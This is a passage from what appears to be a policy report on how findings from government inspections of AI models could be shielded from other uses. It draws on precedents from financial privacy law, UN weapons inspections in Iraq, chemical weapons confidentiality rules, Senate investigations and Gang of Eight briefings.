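The Office of Financial Research spent $100.5 million in fiscal 2025 and expects to spend $62.0 million in fiscal 2027. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* attributes almost all of the drop in fiscal 2027 to the end of one-time costs such as severance pay. The office also shut down the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a platform it had designed for all the Financial Stability Oversight Council's agencies to analyze data together, but kept its internal platform.

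The office now collects data on a type of repurchase agreement, a short-term loan backed by securities, that regulators could not previously observe. This added more than $5 trillion in lending to the $7 trillion already visible. The office now has a smaller staff to analyze and protect all this data.

The council has shrunk less, from 36 full-time positions in fiscal 2024 to 30 in fiscal 2026 and 2027, according to its budget documents. It still meets, most recently on September 29, when it approved a budget of about $9.3 million for the council's office and its insurance expert (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026)). In July it heard from its Artificial Intelligence Working Group (Treasury Department, *READOUT* (2026)), so it is a plausible future recipient of findings about AI models.

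### When the government wants the data for something else

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts the use of bank records for a new purpose. An agency that has obtained a person's bank records under the Act may transfer them to another agency only if an official certifies in writing that there is reason to believe they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, or to certain intelligence work, within the second agency's jurisdiction. The first agency must normally send the customer a copy of the certification within 14 days after the transfer, so the customer learns afterwards who has the records and why.

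Bank regulators can exchange records and examination reports with each other without these steps. They can also send records to the Justice Department when they find evidence of a federal crime while supervising a bank. Prosecutors may use those records only for criminal cases and a short list of related civil ones, and must return them when the case ends. However, the Act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so an AI company could not rely on it.

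On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on eliminating "information silos". To help identify waste, fraud and abuse, it required agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change any guidance that impeded this sharing. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it removed many limits that agencies had set for themselves but none set by statute.

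A dispute over tax records soon tested a statutory limit on data sharing. Federal law makes tax information confidential, and officials who disclose it illegally can go to prison. But the law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share some of it for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The IRS had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns and assured them of confidentiality. On April 7, 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum allowing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request the addresses of people it was investigating for crimes such as staying in the country after a removal order.

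Immigrant groups sued, but in May Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement, reasoning that on its face it allowed only what the statute allowed. In August, ICE requested information on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied addresses for roughly 47,000. In a separate case that November, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law in practice, partly because ICE's request had not met the statute's conditions. An appeals court upheld Friedrich's decision in February 2026.

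The two trial rulings conflict less than they seem to, because one judge examined the agreement and the other examined what the agencies had actually done. Congress had not changed the relevant law. The executive branch adopted a broader reading of an old exception, and ICE had held the addresses for more than three months by the time a court stopped the transfers.

### What a limit on AI findings would need

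These cases suggest that limits on use are only moderately secure in a statute and much less secure in a memorandum or an agency's guidance. Most protections for AI test results are of the weaker kind. A later administration could renegotiate the memoranda, as this one already has, or revise the unpublished framework. The 2025 order's access clause doesn't cover the NSA's classified findings, but it could cover unclassified ones at the Commerce Department's testing center. Because AI developers sell to the government, evidence that a developer exaggerated its safeguards could plausibly count as evidence of fraud.

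Banning every new use would be a mistake. If an inspector found that a company had concealed a dangerous failure, a rule against telling prosecutors would mostly protect the company. The Financial Privacy Act is a better model. It requires an official to put the reason for a transfer in writing and prosecutors to give the records back. An AI law could improve on it by also requiring officials to notify the company before the transfer, except where that would spoil an investigation. The tax plaintiffs could go to court because they knew about the agreement, and a developer would likewise need to know about a transfer to challenge it.

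Even then, a court might act too late if someone can misuse the finding within a day. Inspectors can limit sharing more dependably by leaving working attacks and training methods, like model weights, at the company, where a new sharing policy would not affect them, and taking away only a conclusion.

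## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and the intelligence agencies

The tax agency's agreement with immigration officers put information to a use that the people who supplied it had not expected. Iraq did expect such a use when it received inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) from 1991 to 1998. It complained that foreign powers were using the inspectors to spy, which was partly true, and the complaint helped to destroy UNSCOM.

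### Why the inspectors needed spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. UNSCOM dealt with the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the nuclear program. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that people had expected quick results because they thought the oil embargo would push Iraq to declare everything. Instead, Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons program, and checking its declarations turned into "hide and seek".

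Inspectors need intelligence to find hidden items, and the UN had no satellites or agents of its own. The United States and France supplied overhead photographs, and defectors told their stories to governments. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff who were lent by governments and still paid by them, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged when it planned a successor. Many inspectors therefore worked for a government that might be supplying intelligence and would certainly be interested in the results.

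Information soon flowed from UNSCOM to governments as well. In Gellman's *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (1999), a *Washington Post* article, UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, recalled that American team leaders had reported straight to Washington in 1991 and that he had stopped it. But UNSCOM's inspection teams, some with nearly 100 people, kept traveling through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way in and debriefed on the way out. A government could learn a great deal this way without stealing anything.

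UNSCOM's leaders agreed to an operation, code-named Shake the Tree, that eavesdropped on the short-range radios Iraqi officials used to direct the hiding of evidence. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* repeated a report that in 1998 an American device was sending intercepts by satellite to the NSA, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM. The United States kept the rest, which were valuable because the units guarding Iraq's weapons secrets also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein.

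### What came out in 1999

In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe*, citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that Clinton administration officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to eavesdrop as part of a plan to overthrow Saddam. The officials did confirm that they had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request and kept information that was irrelevant to disarmament, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

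Gellman's article, published in March, described a second operation that UNSCOM had not requested. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons plants and laboratories across Iraq, and in 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary Iraqi military traffic, which was useful to American war planners but not to UNSCOM. An official explained that Washington hadn't wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the danger that the operation would discredit arms inspection, and decided it was unlikely to be discovered. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions, and the British intercepted his report and asked the NSA what was going on.

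The evidence for the first operation is stronger, because officials admitted it. The account of the second rests on unnamed officials and on documents that Gellman described. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been told about it. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Press accounts also disagreed about who had done the spying. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that *The New York Times* described a single CIA spy setting up an eavesdropping device, while *Time* described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs. Blix accepted in 2010 that some inspectors had come from intelligence services and "performed a sort of dual function", though he didn't know how often.

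### Access and trust afterwards

The revelations did not drive the inspectors out, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the air strikes. Its second chairman, Richard Butler, already under fire in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Blix. Inspections did not resume until November 2002, and Blix thought the American military build-up was the main reason Iraq allowed them to.

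Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991, but it had other secrets to keep from inspectors. According to an FBI agent's summary of a 2004 conversation, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, the captured Saddam said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American reprisals for refusing inspectors. As a prisoner, he may well have made his motives sound better than they were, but Blix gave a similar explanation that year. In *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004), Blix said Saddam had a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign agencies where Iraq kept its conventional weapons, which would then become easy targets. Other governments could read Iraq's reluctance as a sign that it still had the forbidden weapons.

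### Intelligence in, nothing out

A panel that the Security Council set up in early 1999 had already recommended most of the remedies. Its report called for inspectors with a clear UN identity, more staff on the UN's own payroll, and a relationship with intelligence providers that was "one-way only". It also recommended that the inspectorate buy its monitoring equipment independently. Independent purchasing matters because a rule about what inspectors may tell governments does not prevent a government from hiding antennas in the equipment.

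UNMOVIC's plan followed this advice closely. Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Intelligence would go through the chairman or one small office, whose head would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Staff would have access to a central database on a need-to-know basis. Blix also dropped the Bahrain base and sent his teams through Cyprus.

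Blix explained his reasoning most clearly in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today. He valued tips, but he thought disinformation was almost as common as information, so he wanted one professional to assess what came in. The government that supplied a tip would decide how much further it could be shared, a form of originator control. Suppliers would get nothing in return, because "we are not in the intelligence-trading business", though inspectors could tell governments what sort of information would help the inspections. Blix would dismiss any inspector he found working for another agency.

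Under the one-way rule, UNMOVIC still reported its findings to the Security Council, where the United States and Britain, as permanent members, received them along with the other members. The rule was meant to stop private reports to the governments that had supplied the best intelligence.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought cutting off all private reports was shortsighted. A government that never hears whether its tips were right can't tell good sources from bad ones, so its tips won't improve, and it may stop sending them. With feedback, it can correct its assessment and send the inspectors more useful information, or prosecute a company that illegally exported equipment to Iraq. The institute wanted a controlled exchange about the inspectors' mission and agreed that governments should not use inspections for separate spying.

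The objection that inspectors who return nothing will receive less is a good one, and Blix seems to have half accepted it in practice. He told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had "probably" let suppliers know whether their tips had led to anything. He said a more rigid chairman would have told them to wait for the report to the Council. Telling a supplier what came of its own tip reveals very little else. There is little evidence on whether inspectors who return nothing do receive less. UNMOVIC went on receiving intelligence, and in February 2003 Blix said that it had been useful and had in one case led to documents, according to the Iraq Inquiry's report. The Security Council's panel had expected secrecy to help, because governments would send more intelligence to an organization they trusted to protect it. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can say how much more UNMOVIC would have received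 on other terms.

The rule was also hard to enforce. Shortly before the war, an American official showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside his office. He suspected a member of staff or a break-in to the secure fax, but never found out which (MacAskill, *Blix*).

### How chemical inspectors handle secrets

UNMOVIC had a short plan for protecting confidential information, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex and a long policy under it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, visits commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so its rules must also protect trade secrets.

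The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* begins by limiting what inspectors collect. They may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they see. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up at that plant. Inspectors may not tell any outside government what they learn about a member state, which would rule out debriefings like those in Bahrain.

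Whatever the inspectors do take away gets a classification. The policy on confidentiality, in the version from the OPCW (2017), has three levels, which depend on the damage that disclosure could do to the convention, a state or a company:

- **Restricted** information would be prejudicial if disclosed. Routine confidential correspondence is an example.
- **Protected** information could cause substantial damage. Inspection reports and unpublished details of production processes usually belong here.
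- **Highly protected** information would cause serious damage. Examples are chemical samples, process diagrams and lists of a plant's customers.

The state that provides the information chooses its classification level, and inspectors treat anything sensitive that arrives unmarked as highly protected. But a state can't use classification to hide a violation or to keep relevant facts out of the inspectors' preliminary findings.

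A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it. Who may read it is a separate decision, based on need to know. Each job description specifies what its holder may read, and the OPCW records every time a staff member opens confidential material. It must also give a state 30 days' notice before giving a new employee access to information about that state. Some material, including national declarations and general reports on verification, still goes to every member government, because each state needs assurance that the others are complying. Those governments must protect the material and, if asked, explain how they do so.

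Release to anyone else, such as another international organization, is harder. Either the state concerned has to agree, or one of the OPCW's two governing bodies has to decide that the recipient has a clear need connected with the convention. Before the body decides, the director-general has to put the information into a less sensitive form where possible and may propose conditions, such as that the recipient sees it only on a screen during a meeting or destroys it after a set time.

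The director-general has to investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if there are sufficient signs of a violation even without a complaint. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if nothing gets out. The director-general can suspend a suspect during the investigation, and afterwards writes a full report for those directly involved and a version without the confidential details for any member state that requests it. Staff face disciplinary measures, former staff can lose benefits, and in serious cases the director-general can waive immunity so that a national court can try the person responsible. A 20-member commission hears disputes between a state and the organization. It was still meeting in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

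A company benefits less from this than a government does. A state's allegation alone obliges the director-general to investigate. A chemical manufacturer that suspects a leak has to persuade its own government to complain, or hope that the director-general considers the signs of a violation sufficient to investigate. The organization is also not liable for breaches by its staff, so the manufacturer must try to recover its losses elsewhere.

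### What carries over to AI companies

An American agency inspecting American companies would be in a much stronger position than UNSCOM. Congress could give it powers that courts enforce, and a company couldn't expel it as Iraq expelled the UN. The company would also often want the intelligence agencies involved. If inspectors found signs that foreign hackers had reached a model's weights, both the company and the country would be better off if counterintelligence officers were told that day, so a strict one-way rule would be a mistake here.

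Saddam's reason for caution can apply even without hostility between states. An AI developer with an adequate safety program may still have training methods, customer contracts or embarrassing internal arguments that it doesn't want export-control officials or a spy agency to read. If it expects inspectors to pass everything on, it can answer questions narrowly, send requests through its lawyers and write less down. Inspectors may then suspect it of hiding a dangerous model. American testing is currently voluntary, so a company can also show inspectors less.

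An AI inspectorate could adopt a compromise from the argument over UNMOVIC. Intelligence agencies would send it tips and hear whether each one proved right, but would have to file a recorded request for anything more. Inspectors would work only for the inspectorate, which would buy its own monitoring tools. This arrangement could not cover the cyber tests that the NSA already helps to design, but it could cover what inspectors learn from a company's files and staff. The OPCW's practice of giving notice before a new person gains access would also suit AI companies, which don't know who reads their test results.

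These protections would matter most to a foreign developer, or under the plan for the United States and China to inspect each other's AI companies. Those inspectors would work for a rival government that wanted the other side's training methods for its own companies. Blix dealt with this problem by employing people who answered to no government, but that would not be possible if each country sent its own inspectors.

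## The London Whale investigation: bank examination files before a Senate committee

Congress sets the budgets of US inspection agencies, writes the laws they work under and can demand their files. The agencies therefore can't refuse to share information with it, whereas UNMOVIC, the second UN inspectorate in Iraq, could decline to trade information with foreign intelligence agencies. Congressional committees can also publish what they get. In March 2013 a Senate subcommittee published internal emails from the government examiners who supervised JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, and who had missed disastrous trades there.

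### A $6.2 billion loss

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits, according to Zeissler and Metrick's *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (2014). Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that gain or lose value as borrowers look more or less likely to default. The bank called the portfolio a hedge against losses elsewhere. In December 2011 it told the office to cut its risk, but over the next three months the traders' positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, and many of the new contracts would gain only if companies' credit improved. The office's position in one credit index equaled 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading, so it could not sell quickly without moving the price against itself. In April 2012 newspapers reported the bets of a trader nicknamed the London Whale, and the losses eventually reached about $6.2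 billion.

### Files from the bank and from its supervisor

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by the Democrat Carl Levin, collected nearly 90,000 documents and held more than 50 interviews and briefings. Most exhibits in its hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), carry a code showing who supplied them. The bank's emails, chat logs and telephone transcripts mostly have JPMorgan codes, and the examiners' emails have codes from their agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

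A few of JPMorgan's own papers, including a slide presentation on its risk limits, also have OCC codes. Senators could therefore get a bank's documents from its regulator without asking the bank. If an AI developer gave an inspector a copy of an internal presentation, legislators could get it from the inspector in the same way.

The exhibit list does not show which documents the subcommittee subpoenaed and which it requested. Some material clearly came in reply to questions, such as the written answers the bank and the OCC gave to supplementary questions after the hearing. A committee that can issue a subpoena often gets what it wants by asking, which makes the distinction less important. The distinction mattered most for the London traders at the center of the affair, who lived beyond the reach of a Senate subpoena and declined to be interviewed.

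### What the examiners had written

One group of 21 exhibits in the record covers the OCC's oversight. It contains emails and one set of handwritten notes but no formal examination letter, although a second volume prints other documents cited in the subcommittee's report. The emails reveal more than a letter would have, because the examiners wrote them to each other while the losses were growing.

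In April 2012 one examiner asked another whether the investment office's regular report was still arriving, because "I don't recall seeing it lately". When the OCC asked about the office's valuation reports, a JPMorgan employee apologized for not sending February's and supplied it with March's. In mid-April an OCC email described the Whale issue as closed. A week later the agency's market summary noted that the office had exceeded its $1 billion stress limit, a cap on projected losses in a crisis, for the second week running.

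By May the examiners were frustrated. One had received the investment office's daily profit figures only once. Another could not reconcile a $700 million dispute over collateral with the much smaller reserves the bank had set aside. A third recalled that Ina Drew, who ran the office, had responded to earlier criticism by lecturing an examiner for 45 minutes.

The handwritten notes about a May 2012 briefing for Senate staff may be the most important document for anyone designing oversight. They describe the trades as an effort to hedge the bank's credit risk, a common practice and a sound one if done properly. That same month, an OCC official mocked the strategy in an internal email as a "make believe voodoo magic" hedge. Senators relying on the briefing alone would have heard roughly the bank's version, and they learned what examiners thought only because they got the files.

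JPMorgan's own documents showed that a new risk model had cut its Chief Investment Office's reported value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day, by 44 percent. Traders had valued their positions at the most favorable end of the market's price range. In one recorded call, an employee told a colleague who wanted to minimize the bank's capital requirements not to "put these things in email". The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan had tried to hide losses from regulators and the public, and that the OCC had failed to discover and properly investigate the trades.

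### Was anyone harmed?

Nobody appears to have shown that publication gave a competitor a usable secret or drove away the bank's customers. This is partly because JPMorgan had closed or transferred most of the positions months earlier, so other traders could no longer bet against them. The bank had also published its own account in January 2013. The subcommittee sealed one set of JPMorgan attachments and kept its interview records out of the public volumes.

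Supervisors usually fear that banks may say less to examiners if they expect the conversations to be published, and that examiners may stop writing candid emails. This harm is harder to observe. JPMorgan's staff were already keeping awkward matters out of writing before the Senate investigated, so the Whale files can't show how much publication adds to that habit. Publication did harm several employees and examiners by attaching their names to embarrassing messages, though an investigation of who knew what could hardly have avoided that.

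### Why confidentiality law did not stop the Senate

The OCC treats examination reports, letters to banks and internal memoranda as non-public, even when somebody else holds them, under rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. In court it can also claim the bank examination privilege, which *United Western Bank v. Office of Thrift Supervision* describes as a qualified protection for examiners' opinions and recommendations, but not for facts. The privilege is meant to keep banks and regulators talking openly. The remark about voodoo magic was the sort of opinion that the OCC might have withheld from someone suing JPMorgan, but it became public when the Senate printed it.

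An agency cannot use FOIA to withhold information from a congressional committee. FOIA's exemptions limit what the public can demand, and the Act states that it is "not authority to withhold information from Congress". Other secrecy laws often make the same exception. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) cites a statute that protects business information companies often volunteer to an agency, but expressly permits disclosure to either house of Congress or any committee or subcommittee.

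In *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), a case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, an oil company tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from giving a House subcommittee Ashland's estimates of natural gas reserves. Everyone agreed that the estimates were valuable trade secrets. Ashland argued that Congress would inevitably make them public, which the FTC's statute forbade the commission to do. The court said judges must presume that committees will act responsibly, and it found no substantial evidence that this one would publish the data. It did not decide what would happen if a committee plainly intended to publish.

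The FTC's answer to Representative John Moss depended on the capacity in which he requested Ashland's data. He first wrote as an individual member, and the FTC treated his letter as an ordinary FOIA request and refused. When he wrote again three weeks later as the subcommittee's chairman, the commission agreed. Judge George MacKinnon dissented, partly because he thought the subpoena that followed broke the House's rules.

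The issue arose again in the D.C. Circuit's *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), in which MacKinnon wrote the court's opinion. A Senate subcommittee was considering a bill to stop oil companies from owning other fuels, and it wanted the companies' data on uranium mines. By then the companies accepted that Congress could obtain trade secrets. They asked the court to require ten days' notice before any transfer and an assurance that nothing would become public unless a majority of the committee voted to release it.

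The court refused both, reasoning that a compulsory delay could obstruct an urgent investigation and that judges should not write voting rules for Congress. But it required the FTC to tell Congress when material was confidential, and to release trade secrets only on a proper request from a committee, a subcommittee or a chair acting for one. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, the D.C. Circuit later described these cases as holding that the commission may not deny Congress such documents.

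These decisions interpret the FTC's statute, and the Justice Department reserved its position in Ashland on whether agencies must obey a request without a subpoena. The decisions are less convincing when they claim that a transfer to Congress doesn't injure a company if it isn't public, because the transfer increases the number of people who could leak the secret. The court answered that a company could sue whoever leaked it, but a lawsuit would do little to help a developer whose training methods had already reached a rival.

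### Members who publish

Such a suit might not be possible. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members of Congress "in any other Place" about their legislative work, so courts can't punish them for it. The clause covers what they say in hearings and put in committee reports. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held that he could not be questioned about the meeting, but that the clause did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher. It later held that the clause does not protect press releases or newsletters either.

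JPMorgan could therefore have done little to punish the senators who published its emails at a hearing, and it had to rely on the subcommittee's judgment about what to seal.

Senator Bernie Sanders took a riskier route in August 2011, when his office gave *The Wall Street Journal* confidential data from the CFTC, the futures regulator. The data showed who held large oil positions in the summer of 2008, when prices hit a record. Sanders argued that speculators had driven up the price and that the public had a right to know who they were. The law bars the commission from publishing an individual trader's positions, though the commission may give them to congressional committees.

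Sanders probably had weaker constitutional protection than Levin, because sending documents to a newspaper looks much more like Gravel's book deal than his subcommittee meeting. The data were three years old, so, like the Whale positions, they were of limited value to rival traders. But the companies named had no hearing at which to explain their trades, and readers got a list of positions without the kind of emails and testimony that explained the JPMorgan documents. A list of holdings on one date can't establish who moved the price. Sanders had a fair argument for disclosure, but the CFTC could have achieved much of its purpose by publishing totals for each type of trader.

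### Bargaining over access

Courts are reluctant to decide these disputes, so committees and agencies usually settle them by negotiation. An agency may first offer a briefing, then copies with names or technical details blacked out. If that isn't enough, committee staff may read the full documents in a closed room, where they can take notes but not make copies. A committee can accept these limits for most of a file and insist on complete copies of the few documents it needs. Both sides have reason to compromise, because the committee can subpoena the documents but a court fight would delay getting them.

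In the best-known example, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T in 1976 for government letters asking it to help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was prepared to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either branch and sent them back to negotiate. Under the plan being discussed, staff would read edited FBI memoranda and check a sample of the originals to test whether the editing was honest.

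Companies mostly negotiate for advance notice of disclosure. In the uranium case, the FTC had promised in writing to give the companies ten days' notice whenever that was "reasonably possible". After the subcommittee demanded immediate access, two of them got 23 hours' notice. They still obtained an injunction, so even short notice can be useful. The D.C. Circuit recognized that an agency might be bound by an agreement to notify a company before disclosure, and suggested in a footnote that the FTC should tell companies immediately about any proper request for their trade secrets. Congress later added a similar duty to the FTC's statute for material that a company has marked confidential.

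Notice gives a company's lawyers time to point out that a page contains a password or a customer's name, which the agency's staff might not recognize as sensitive, but it does not give the company a veto. Committees have little reason to object to notice except when a company might use the time to destroy evidence.

### AI findings and the Congress of 2027

Washington lawyers expect the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas. It could demand reports from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, as well as the center's agreements with developers and its correspondence about the halt to publication. A committee's demand would have much more legal force than the letters individual members sent about the center in 2026.

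The executive branch would have a weak case for refusing to give Congress unclassified test results. Trade secrets did not stop the transfer in Ashland or Exxon, and the center's memoranda with developers do not bind Congress. The department could reasonably ask for time to notify the developer and for a secure place to keep the files.

Classified findings, such as the NSA's results on covered frontier models, are different because the executive branch claims constitutional authority to control who sees them. It would probably offer the results to the intelligence committees or, in the most sensitive cases, brief only a handful of congressional leaders. A commerce committee investigating whether CAISSI does its job might get only a summary.

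The president could claim executive privilege over advice that he or his close advisers received, and that claim might cover some of the informal reports that a White House office reportedly requested from CAISSI's staff. The claim would be much weaker for the underlying test results, which exist whether or not anyone discussed them with the White House. Agencies can also try to withhold drafts and internal opinions, as the Federal Reserve might have done with its deliberations. A committee would resist, because in the Whale case the examiners' emails were the evidence that the supervisor had privately doubted what it told Senate staff.

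If officials refuse, Congress has limited means to make them comply. It can hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and has long declined to do so when the president has claimed privilege. A civil suit can outlast the two-year Congress that started it. Cutting an agency's budget or holding up a nomination may work faster.

A committee could also bypass the executive and subpoena the developers, or the private evaluators now working inside them. A contract that lets OpenAI redact an evaluator's public report would not excuse the evaluator from giving Congress the full report. The companies have no copy of the unpublished testing framework, so the committee would have to ask the executive or the people who attended the briefings about it.

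The Whale investigation is reassuring mainly about sharing old information. If a company has not yet fixed a weakness in its model's safeguards, disclosing how to exploit it is more dangerous than disclosing a list of closed trades. An AI inspectorate could store the working attack separately, under restricted access, and still give a committee a complete record of when it found the weakness, whom it told and how long the company took to respond. A few cleared staff could check the attack itself in a secure room.

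## Gang of Eight briefings: telling eight members of Congress

The executive branch considers some secrets too sensitive to share even in a committee's secure room. For one kind, US law lets the president tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. If the NSA's classified tests found something alarming in an unreleased AI model, officials might well propose briefing only this group. They could then say they had informed Congress, while adding only eight people who could leak the finding.

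### What the statute requires

The procedure comes from the law on covert action, which is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must approve each covert action in writing and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, lets the president tell only the eight, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses, if he determines that this limit is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States".

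Congress created the Gang of Eight exception in 1980, after President Carter had told neither intelligence committee in advance about his failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could notify a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. In 1991 negotiators from both chambers wrote that the exception was for operations so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own staff just as strictly.

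Critics complained that presidents overused the exception. In 2009 the House committee tried to give the committees control over it, but the White House threatened a veto. The law that passed in 2010 left the decision with the president and added conditions:

- He must give the eight his reasons in writing.
- Within 180 days he must either give all members of both committees access or send the eight a new statement of why the limit is still essential.
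- In the meantime he must tell the other committee members that only the eight received the notice, and give them a general description of it.
- He must keep a record of which members received it and when.

A president can renew the limit on briefings to these eight members every 180 days, indefinitely. The members have no veto, though they can object directly to the president or try to persuade their colleagues to cut the funding.

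### Briefings outside the statute

Officials also brief the eight on especially sensitive intelligence matters that are not covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that the statute does not address this practice. Sometimes officials brief only the four committee leaders, known as the Gang of Four, which is also a custom that no law requires. The 2010 conditions apply to covert action, so a customary briefing needs no written reasons and no review after 180 days, and the rest of the committee may never hear of it.

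A briefing on an AI test would almost certainly be of the customary kind, because testing an American company's model is not an attempt to influence conditions abroad. The NSA has a separate duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities, but the intelligence director's rules let each agency determine which activities it must report. The Commerce Department's testing center doesn't have that duty because it isn't an intelligence agency.

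### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and NSA discussed a secret program with the four committee leaders. The NSA was intercepting, without warrants, international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of ties to al Qaeda. The same day, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", as CBS News reported. Because security restrictions barred him from consulting staff or his own lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program, according to the text of the letter on the blog Emptywheel.

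Officials had told Rockefeller about the program, but he could not judge it without a lawyer to say whether it was legal and an engineer to say whether the NSA could confine itself to the calls it described. The reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied to Rockefeller, according to a passage from Risen's book that the digital-rights group EFF highlighted.

After the press exposed the program in December 2005, Rockefeller released the letter. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, said that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in almost three years and called the release "a bit disingenuous". The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reported Rockefeller's reply that he had raised concerns from the first day. The public had little way to tell who was right because the meetings were secret.

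The restriction may not have had a legal basis. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the surveillance program was not covert action and so should not have come under the limited procedure, according to the newsletter Secrecy News.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Rockefeller was briefed, but Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was not told before the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. He said he learned of it on Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. The covert action statute exempts traditional military activities, so Himes was relying mostly on custom when he expected to be told beforehand.

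Two days after the bombing, officials posted a preliminary damage assessment on CAPNET, the system they use to share classified information with Congress. The next afternoon CNN, followed by *The New York Times*, reported the assessment's conclusion that the strikes had set Iran back by only months. The administration said it would post less. One official explained in Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) that "almost as soon as we put the information on CAPNET, it leaks". Republicans on the House committee took the complaint seriously. Brian Fitzpatrick, a former FBI agent, said in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) that briefers are often afraid to speak honestly because they don't trust Congress to keep quiet.

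The timing hints at a leak through Congress, but people in the executive branch also had the assessment, because the Pentagon's intelligence agency wrote it. Good Morning America noted that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came through CAPNET. Himes and the House committee's Republican chair, Rick Crawford, told the attorney general and the FBI director in a joint letter that they knew of no evidence about who had leaked the assessment (Crawford and Himes, 2025). They promised to review their committee's controls and said they expected full reporting to continue. But lawmakers briefly stopped receiving reports from the intelligence director's office after the Iran strikes, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026).

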